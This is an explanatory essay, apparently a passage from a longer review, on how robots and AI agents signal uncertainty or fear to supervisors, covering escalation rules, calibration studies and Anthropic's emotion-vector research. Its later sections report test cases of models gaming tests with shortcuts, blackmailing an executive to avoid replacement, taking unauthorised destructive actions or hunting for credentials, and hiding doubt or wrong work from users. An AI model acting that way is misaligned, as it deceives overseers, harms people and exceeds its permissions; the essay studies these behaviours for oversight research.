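The first difficulty in a public place is getting anyone to respond. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, built a robot that looked like a delivery vehicle and had it stop at a puddle full of leaves on a university campus. Two lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of what the robot was unsure about and a request for help. Two researchers secretly operated the robot. When few people stopped, the researchers added a waving flagpole and later a two-note beep.

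In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. By the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people walked past during those hours, although the robot was not stuck the whole time. The flag made little difference. At the first location, people helped about 2.3 times an hour without it and twice an hour with it. More people glanced at the robot once it beeped, but few did anything else.

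The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help. Two took the waving flag for a greeting, and three took the beep as a warning not to bump into the robot. Another nine understood that it was in trouble but left it alone, often because it was someone else's property or seemed to need a professional. A paid supervisor would not doubt whose job it was to help, but could still misread an unfamiliar gesture.

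Among those who helped, ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards and one trusted it less. The added trust was probably unwarranted, because an admission of doubt can make a machine seem more intelligent than it is. Five people thought that asking for help was part of the robot's training, but a researcher was driving it with a gamepad.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) found no sign that expressiveness makes people more forgiving of a robot's errors. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. For half of them, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for the other half it said the same things without moving. Pepper made no errors in the first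 two sessions, but in the third it interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and defended its advice illogically. Its influence on their decisions fell by more than half, and trust dropped sharply in both groups.

The researchers go further and argue that expressiveness makes errors more damaging, but their evidence for this is less direct. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, a summary of their own study, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence on participants whether or not it was expressive. The two groups differed mainly in how participants' brains responded. In the expressive group alone, closer coordination between two areas at the front of the brain predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust and less influence. These correlations are exploratory and come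 from about 25 young men. The robot, Pepper, made nods that did not express fear, and its errors were not false warnings, so the study is only indirect evidence about a robot that shows fear for no reason.

Making a machine more likeable may not make it more useful. In *The impact of expressing emotion within explainable AI in human-agent teamwork*, Wang (2024) added emotion to the explanations of a simulated rescue agent. People liked the agent more and sent it more messages, and teams with more messages performed better. But Wang could not show that emotion itself improved team performance.

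### Why emotion might work

Researchers usually argue that people read emotion quickly, without training, and as a sign of urgency. The evidence for speed is mixed. Some of Moshkina's participants moved at the first hint, but the lights Akgun and colleagues tested did not make anyone faster.

Whether people can recognise a robot's emotion without training seems to depend on the robot's body. Most people recognised Nao's crouch from a short video without preparation, while about 40% of Akgun and colleagues' participants could not learn five light patterns even after practice. People have seen cowering bodies and heard shaking voices all their lives, but they have to be taught that a dim red strip means fear. An AI agent that communicates in text therefore can't rely on this familiarity.

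The evidence is strongest for urgency. People responded to the words "we need to evacuate immediately" only when the robot also looked or sounded nervous. Moshkina explains this with two psychological theories, that people catch emotions from others and that they treat their own feelings as information about how serious a situation is. Participants who saw the robot crouch did report more nervousness than those in the calm group. But unease caught from a machine probably feels much the same whether or not the danger is real, so it is a poor guide to which warnings deserve a response.

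### Obeying a warning and judging it

A supervisor with good judgement acts on justified warnings and dismisses mistaken ones. Suppose a robot gives 100 warnings, of which 40 are justified, and the supervisor responds differently to three displays:

| Display | Acts on justified warnings | Acts on mistaken warnings | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 |
| Equally fearful every time | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 44 |
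| More fearful when danger is more likely | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 74 |

Both fearful displays raise compliance with justified warnings from 50% to 80%. They would therefore look equally good in an experiment that used only justified warnings, even though one leads to worse decisions overall than the plain display and the other to much better ones.

In Moshkina's experiment, the supposed danger was the same whether the robot looked calm or afraid. The robot's expression therefore gave participants no extra information about the danger, but they responded to the display anyway. Scheutz and colleagues' battery warnings were also true for every participant. These results show that a display of fear can raise compliance, but not whether it can improve judgement.

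Higher compliance can help even when judgement doesn't improve. If ignoring a real danger does ten times as much harm as responding unnecessarily, the decisions in the table add up to 230 units of harm with the plain display and 128 with the display that is always fearful. But at that ratio, raising compliance equally for real and false warnings reduces total harm only if more than one warning in 11 is real. An AI agent whose warnings are real 8% of the time falls just below that threshold, so making all its warnings frightening would do slightly more harm than good, even before counting the trust it would lose with each mistaken warning.

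One of the researchers on the Pepper study told George Mason University that trust in human–robot teams should be calibrated, not just maximised. Designers could apply the same standard to compliance by comparing how much a display increases responses to real dangers with how much it increases responses to false alarms.

### An experiment that would test judgement

A better experiment would have each participant supervise a simulated robot through many warnings, some justified and some mistaken, with a camera view that lets a careful person tell them apart. One group would get plain text, another a siren with a flashing light, and a third a frightened voice and posture. The same estimate of danger would drive all three displays. The researchers would also match the siren and the fear display for loudness, length and timing, so that the fear display could not do better just because it was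 more noticeable.

In some trials the robot should cower from something that the camera plainly shows to be harmless, such as a shadow. In others it should show no fear while a real danger approaches, to test whether people relax too much. Participants should lose time or money whenever they stop the robot unnecessarily. Otherwise obeying every warning would be the sensible strategy, as it probably was in Moshkina's laboratory, where participants lost nothing by walking to the exit.

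The study would also have to be larger and longer. If each person made only one decision, it would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50% to 60%. Repeated decisions would reduce that number, but a study with groups of 14 can reliably detect only very large effects. A cowering robot is novel at first but may become irritating after dozens of displays, so participants should come back over several weeks while real dangers become rare.

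The case for an emotional display would be strong if people who saw a robot display fear acted on more of the justified warnings than the siren group did, but no more of the mistaken ones. If they acted on more of both, the display would only have made them more obedient, which might be useful in an evacuation but not with an agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day. If their responses rose in the first week and then fell, they would have learned to ignore displays of fear much as they do other alarms.

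## Do AI agents know when to ask for help?

A frightened voice or a plain text prompt can help a supervisor only if the machine uses it at the right time. Whenever an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, it is also choosing not to ask for help first. To choose well, it needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong and some idea of whether a person could improve the result.

### The escalation rule

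Suppose an agent has a probability p of being right. An error costs c_w, and a human check costs c_l, mostly in the person's time. If the agent acts alone, it loses (1 − p)c_w on average. If it asks, and the human always gets the answer right, it loses c_l. The agent should therefore escalate when:

(1 − p)c_w > c_l, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

If a wrong payment costs 100 and a human check costs 5, an agent should escalate whenever it is less than 95% sure. An agent that is right 85% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 97% will act alone and lose an average of 15 per payment, when checking would have cost 5. Too little confidence also wastes money. An agent that is right 99% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 90% will always ask, at a cost of 5 per payment, when acting alone would have lost an average of 1.

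*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises expected loss if the agent's estimates are calibrated, and that a consistent bias in either direction raises it.

Human supervisors can be wrong, which lowers the confidence below which an agent should ask for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses an agent that can hand over to a stronger but fallible model. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold falls from 1 − c_l ÷ c_w to q − c_l ÷ c_w, where c_l is the loss from asking and c_w is the loss from a wrong action. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the payment agent should ask only when its confidence is below 85%. At exactly 85%, its expected loss is 15 whether or not it asks, since asking loses 5 on the check and an average of 10 on the helper's errors. If the supervisor approves prompts by habit, asking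 adds to the loss without improving the result.

An agent in doubt can sometimes do better by working a little longer before asking, because a quick test may settle the matter without bothering anyone. Shaikh tried this idea on a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one. Handing over partway through an answer gave better results, at the same cost, than deciding once the answer was complete. His analysis also shows that the avoidable loss depends mainly on how well calibrated the agent's estimate is, so a better decision rule can't make up for an agent being confidently wrong.

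### How eight models made the decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models follow anything like this rule. They used four sets of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each of eight models predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included a hint about how reliable the prediction was likely to be, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

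The researchers varied the hint to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for its smaller relative GPT-5-nano. By the escalation rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a check, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad. Two other models escalated so readily that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. The prompts in these runs did not specify how much worse an error was than a check, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But replacing one model with another could greatly and unintentionally change how many questions a company's staff receive.

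In runs without the hint, a model's escalation rate was a rough measure of its confidence in its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's escalation rates implied an average accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments.

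The researchers then tried to correct two of the models. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of a check, which puts the right threshold at 75%, and counted how often each model made the right choice:

| Change to the prompt or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the model the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Let the model reason for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
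| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

After training on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on the film data, which the training had left out. This mostly shows that the model learned the arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at the same four-to-one cost ratio. An agent at work seldom gets such a hint, so it needs another way to estimate the accuracy.

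### Estimating an agent's doubt

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the answer is just more generated text, and training rewards can distort it.

Token probabilities are a more direct sign of uncertainty. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. A model that gives "Tuesday" 95% as the day of a meeting is much more certain than one that gives "Tuesday" 50% and "Thursday" 45%. But probabilities also spread out when a model is choosing between words like "about" and "roughly", where either would do.

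Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. If eight answers out of ten name Tuesday, confidence is roughly 80%. Repeating this at every step of a long task takes a lot of computation, and if the model has a firm misconception, its answers will agree every time but still be wrong. Finally, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and looks for patterns that accompanied past errors. A probe takes little computation to run, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet often do not provide.

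Developers once used such estimates mainly to grade finished answers. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly use them to decide what a model does next, such as searching for information or asking a question. This makes the accuracy of the estimates much more important.

Stated confidence has done badly on long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked a second copy of the same model to review each finished solution and estimate its chance of success:

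| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A supervisor deciding which solutions to check also needs successes to get higher estimates than failures. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before work began did slightly better, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution is reassuring, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

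The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. This drop resembles rising fear, and it was larger in the runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than in those that failed (38 points). A supervisor who stepped in whenever Claude's confidence fell would have interrupted the successful runs at least as often as the failed ones.

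Asking the reviewer to search for bugs worked better than asking it to judge whether the solution was correct. The share of failed tasks given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%, though each review cost about twice as much. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell for successful and failed tasks alike. The other two models' estimates fell more for failed tasks, which is what a supervisor needs, but with 100 tasks Kaddour and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

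### Noticing that something is missing

An agent may also be at risk because it lacks information it needs. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, obscured or contradicted several facts in each. One task involves "quick pit stops" in motor racing but does not define how short a quick stop is. The agent typically finds such a gap only after it has started work, and can then ask a simulated human about it.

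When given all the facts, the four models tested solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When facts were missing and the models had to notice and ask for them, they solved 4–24%. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but did not always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway without showing this doubt to the person who could have helped.

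The benchmark also penalises asking too many questions. Its score for questions combines the share of questions that address a real gap with the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps scores only 14.5%, because 46 of its questions were useless. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a related reward that gave points for relevant questions and deducted them for irrelevant ones. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about recognising gaps.

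Leading agents used to rarely ask for help when they lacked information, but newer models are much better at it. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models from the spring, scores 38. However, every task is missing at least three pieces of information, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise complete instructions and proceed without asking. The simulated human also has every missing fact and is never busy.

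### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in about 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask its users questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that reported the figures from Anthropic's chart.

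The agent asks more questions where it is more likely to go wrong, which is a good sign. But we can't tell from the number of questions whether they came at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or caused by product features such as a planning mode. The categories are also approximate, because another Claude model classified the sessions.

In 35% of stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, so most of the questions were ordinary collaboration and had little to do with danger. When users interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. At least some of those interruptions must have been cases where the agent should have asked first.

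Experienced users rely more on the agent to ask about the actions that matter, because they no longer look at each one. They let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they are still watching.

### How doubt gets lost over many steps

An agent can be justifiably confident in every step of a task and still have a substantial chance of failing. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and a single error ruins the result. An agent that asks for help only when it is less than 95% sure of a step will never ask, yet it will complete the task correctly only about 67% of the time. If a failed task costs $100, the average loss is about $33, so a $5 check of the finished work would be well worth it.

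Doubt also gets lost when one step passes its result to the next. Suppose an agent reads a blurred invoice and decides, with 60% confidence, that the supplier is Ashford Ltd. It writes down the name but not the 60%. It then looks up Ashford's bank account and is 99% sure it has found the right one. The agent now appears to be 99% sure of the payment, although the chance of the money going to the right company is only about 59%.

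*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to carry doubt forward from one step to the next. SAUP combines the doubt from all the steps, giving more weight to those where the agent seems to be drifting off course. TRACER emphasises the riskiest episodes, because an average can hide one very doubtful step among many safe ones. UProp separates doubt that arises at the current step from doubt inherited from earlier ones. AUQ keeps the agent's confidence and the reasons for it in memory, and makes the agent reconsider before acting when confidence is low.

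A single score can alert the next step to a problem but doesn't provide alternative answers. LProp therefore passes on the candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed record of the model's internal activity. In the invoice example, the next step might receive Ashford at 60% and Ashworth at 40%. If it then found an order to Ashworth for the same amount, it could shift the weight to Ashworth before paying.

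Shi and colleagues tested these methods on questions where one model passed its answer to another, which then received new evidence. LProp was best at separating right answers from wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of yes/no questions, 92% of the remaining answers were right after LProp set aside the 30% it rated most doubtful, compared with 82% for the next-best method. The tests used short exchanges between small models, so it is still unclear how well the method would work when an agent takes hundreds of steps that change files or spend money.

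### When help would change the outcome

A perfectly calibrated warning can still come at a time when nobody can help. Suppose an agent correctly reports an 80% risk of failure in two different tasks, each with 100 at stake. In one, it lacks a password that the supervisor knows, and supplying it would raise the chance of success from 20% to 90%. Asking costs 5 and saves 70. In the other, the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file it needs. Asking costs 5 and saves nothing, unless the supervisor can stop further damage. In general:

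gain from asking = (chance of success with help − chance without help) × c_w − c_l

The escalation rule is the special case in which help always succeeds.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distinction matters. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, because they could replay a run to the same point and try different actions from there. At each point they let the agent continue, handed the task to an expert program, or quit, and recorded the results. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over the task was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds of case could not be distinguished by their risk scores.

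The researchers then trained two otherwise identical predictors, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well things would turn out after an intervention. Choices based on the failure predictor fell short of the best possible choice by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the other predictor. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve. Recalibration changes the scores without changing their order, so it cannot separate two cases that started with the same score.

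In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller that had learned from the results of interventions handed over to GPT-5.4 in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The first controller's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer.

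Intervening can also make things worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model that predicted very well when an agent would fail (AUROC 0.94). When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent that it would probably fail. On one set of questions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%, because the interruptions caused many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

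The net effect depends on how often the agent fails (p, in this formula), how many of those failures the intervention rescues (r), and how many successes it ruins (d):

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. Over 100 tasks, it would rescue about 11 and ruin 6, a small gain. At the same rates, with an agent that failed only 40% of the time, it would rescue about 5 and ruin 34.

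Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment. This is sensible, but if an agent seldom succeeds, the pilot will include only a few successes from which to estimate how often intervening ruins them. The two interventions they tested were also crude, since neither told the agent what was wrong. A human supervisor can supply a missing fact or tell the agent to carry on, so human help may do less damage, but this needs to be measured.

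### Systems that call for help during a task

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (October 2026) tested help at every step of 1,864 agent runs. Each time, they gave the agent one of four kinds of help, ranging from a prompt to reflect on the goal to a next action written by a stronger model, and let that version of the run continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 new versions. Measures of doubt were fairly good at identifying runs that would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but poor at identifying the step where help would do the most good. Help at a random step lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded without it.

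The resulting system, VoS, learns from these outcomes how valuable help is at each step. It also limits the share of successful runs that it may disturb. VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of task set, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. When VoS acted during the run, one agent's success rate rose from 52.5% to 71.1% on household tasks, but only from 65.5% to 66.6% on tasks in simulated phone apps.

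None of the help came from a person, and this will be hard to change because a research team can rerun a model 82,000 times but can't ask a supervisor the same question at every step of every task. A company could record what happens each time an agent asks a person for help, but those records would omit the times it should have asked and didn't.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to decide when to call for help. A small, cheap model operates a desktop computer, and after each action the system compares the model's internal state with states from its earlier successes and failures. If the current state looks too much like the failures, the system hands the task to Claude Opus 5. After the handoff, the small model still works out what it would do next every three steps. If its internal state signals trouble, the system makes Claude discard its planned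 action and think again.

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, LEASH completed 73.7% of the tasks, compared with 72.9% for Claude working alone, and cost 19% less. Handing over tasks at random for the same total cost gave a success rate about nine percentage points lower, so the internal signal did help identify when the small model needed help. Wang and colleagues calculate the signal from the small model's internal activity, without asking it how confident it is. But the signal measures resemblance to past failures on similar tasks, and an unfamiliar kind of danger may not resemble any of them.

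## Do language models have fear-like states that a supervisor could use?

A signal that also covered unfamiliar dangers would have to be more general than the one in LEASH, like the anxious state Norman wanted machines to have. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic described patterns inside a language model that partly fit this idea. The patterns correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" and "desperate", respond to dangerous situations as well as to emotional words, and affect what the model does. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, and a supervisor could easily misread the patterns.

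### Finding an emotion inside a model

When a language model processes text, its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers for each token. A direction in these numbers can correspond to a concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call these directions emotion vectors.

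The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all with a character who experiences that emotion. That makes about 205,000 stories. The researchers fed them back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they calculated:

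emotion vector = average activity in stories about one emotion − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also filtered out the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

Researchers can use a vector to take a reading, which measures how strongly the model's current activity points in the vector's direction. A reading can show that fear-like activity accompanies a behaviour. To test whether that activity helps cause the behaviour, researchers can steer the model by adding some of the vector to its activity while it runs.

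To check that the vectors respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose increased from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading just before Claude's reply rose and the "calm" reading fell. In another, the user feels great because the pain has gone, and wants help getting more. The "terrified" reading was still higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message.

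This is a basic requirement for a fear-like signal, because the user in the second message expresses no fear. But a reading that rises with danger is not necessarily calibrated.

A reading of the "afraid" vector also doesn't show who is in danger. The vector responds when a user writes that a burglar is trying to enter their flat, and when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the characters' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as local, because they reflect the emotion most relevant to the current or next few words. They found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's persistent activity, although the model can look back at earlier text and may keep track of emotions that way. A gauge could therefore jump as much for a thriller as for an agent's own mistake. Averaging the reading over hundreds of tokens, as Anthropic does in later work, smooths out brief jumps but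 would not filter out a long thriller.

### Desperation without desperate words

The most relevant readings for a supervisor come from an agent in difficulty. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes a task in which Claude had to write a program to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. The "desperate" reading started low, rose after each failure, and spiked when Claude began considering cheating. All the test lists happened to share a mathematical property, so Claude wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work on lists in general. The reading fell once the shortcut passed.

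The rise would be a useful warning, but a supervisor who checked the gauge only after the job was finished would see a misleadingly low reading and a full set of passed tests, even though the program was wrong. The highest reading during the task would be a better guide than the last one.

The researchers found through steering that the activity partly caused the cheating. Across a set of similar impossible tasks, Claude cheated more when they increased the "desperate" activity and less when they increased the "calm" activity.

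The same pattern appeared in a test of blackmail. Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering it toward "desperate" increased that rate, and steering it toward "calm" reduced it. The released version rarely uses blackmail.

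Lowering "nervous" also led to more blackmail, as though the model had lost some of its hesitation. Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate increase led to more blackmail, but after a large one the model told the whole company about the affair and so had no secret left to threaten to reveal. It is hard to treat all negative emotions as one quantity to keep low when desperation pushed the model towards extreme measures and nervousness seems to have held it back.

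When the researchers lowered "calm" in the coding tasks, Claude's agitation was obvious from outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional language, so a supervisor looking for signs of panic would have found none.

The researchers induced the desperation artificially, so the experiment can't show how often an unsteered model cheats this calmly. It does show that calm-sounding text is poor evidence of a calm internal state.

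### When a relaxed model is more dangerous

Results from a later model complicate the idea that calm is safe. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on tests of the model, examines destructive actions by coding agents. These are hard-to-undo operations that the user has not properly authorised, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database when the user only asked a question about it.

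The researchers took real sessions from inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had an early version of the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Sessions without steering showed the same pattern, with higher readings for positive emotions and lower readings for negative ones before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think.

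| What the researchers changed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raised "desperate" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail and cheating |
| Raised "calm" | Sonnet 4.5 | Less blackmail and cheating |
| Lowered "nervous" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail |
| Raised "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Mythos Preview | Less deliberation, more destructive actions |
| Raised frustration or paranoia | Mythos Preview | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions |

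Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think. If so, calm may help when the danger comes from pressure but do harm when it comes from haste. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but this is a serious problem for a simple alarm. An alarm triggered by high negative readings might catch a desperate model that is cheating but miss a calm agent about to delete a database, while one triggered by low negative readings would go off during hours of routine work.

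A better alarm might be triggered by a mismatch, for example when a model issues a risky command while its caution reading is unusually low. But most of the information would come from knowing that the command is risky. A rule that the model must ask before every irreversible action needs no emotion vector, though it would bring back many of the permission prompts that people approve without reading.

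The card also describes a direction that works more like an alarm, which the researchers label "unsafe and risky code". In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and started searching the computer's memory for them. When the researchers raised this direction strongly, the model searched less and often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to go on. Lowering it also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means, without considering the search or warning the user.

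In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and the model mostly refused only at higher levels. Anthropic's explanation is that weak activity evokes the forbidden idea, while strong activity also evokes its negative associations. To set a sensible alarm threshold for such a direction, someone would first have to test what the model does at each level.

### Emotions or situations?

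In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris (2026) doubts that the vectors represent emotions. Peiris argues that they may instead represent features of the model's situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe hopeless situations in desperate language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also pick up hopeless situations.

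One of Peiris's examples is a session from the Mythos Preview card in which the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. The "desperate" reading rose during the honest attempts. It fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, setting the free variables to zero, and spiked again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented its final proof, which was wrong. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing. She interprets the vectors as following a change in the model's situation, from having no way forward to having one.

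She also points out that steering the model towards either paranoia or perfectionism made it more careful, even though one is an emotion and the other is a character trait. This makes sense if both put the model into something like "a situation that calls for care".

Some parts of her argument are weaker than others. She writes that if desperation drove the cheating, more desperation should have made the text visibly desperate, but people can do desperate things while speaking calmly. People also feel satisfied with wrong answers. She objects that the emotional account can explain almost any result by naming another emotion, but her own account can do much the same by naming another situation.

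A supervisor hardly needs to settle the dispute when an agent is stuck, because "this agent is running out of options" is at least as useful a warning as "this agent is desperate". The dispute matters for dangers that have no emotional counterpart. Suppose a model's activity varies with how few options remain and how likely it is that someone will check the work, but the "desperate" vector points only along the first. The states (3, 0) and (3, 5) would then both give a reading of 3. If the worst behaviour depends mainly on the chance of being checked, a monitor made of 171 emotion vectors could miss it.

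Peiris proposes tests that Anthropic could run on sessions it has already analysed. In some of those sessions the model hid what it had done, and the card reports other internal measures for them but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat there while the other measures were strongly active, emotion monitoring would have a serious gap. For the failed tasks, she would check whether activity linked to cheating begins before desperation rises. If it does, desperation may accompany the cheating without causing it, at least in unsteered runs.

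*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the emotional account for a different reason. It argues that having an emotion involves interpreting a situation in context and then reorganising processing across many systems at once, and that Anthropic's study captures only a fragment of this. The steering results on deliberation slightly weaken the objection, because they suggest that the vectors can change how a model works as well as what it writes. But neither side claims that Claude feels fear. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour and expression modelled on human ones, and state that these do not imply any subjective experience.

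### Gemma's distress

Some models express distress openly. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Google's Gemma and Gemini. They gave the models unsolvable number puzzles, factual questions and ordinary user requests. The user rejected every answer, usually in neutral words such as "No, that's not right." Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each response for distress from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong distress. A second model rescored 260 responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

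In the longest test, the user rejected answers to an impossible puzzle seven times. Responses from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed strong distress in over 70% of these eight-turn runs, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its most extreme responses broke down into capital letters, repeated sad faces and garbled sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were also harshly self-critical ("frankly astounding inability") but stayed coherent.

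Gemma's distress may track criticism more than danger, which would limit its use as a fear-like signal. It rises as the model keeps failing at something it can't do, but the user in these tests followed a script and would have rejected a correct answer too. An agent that makes a serious mistake while the user is pleased with its work might express no distress.

The distress also depends on how a company trained its model. Language models first learn to predict text and then get further training that makes them useful assistants. Soligo and colleagues gave models from three families the beginning of a response to continue. Before the second stage of training, all three families showed broadly similar levels of distress. The second stage increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. On the number puzzles, with a neutral beginning, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations showed strong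 distress, compared with 2% before the second stage and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. A supervisor of several models therefore can't assume that the one showing the least distress is having the least trouble.

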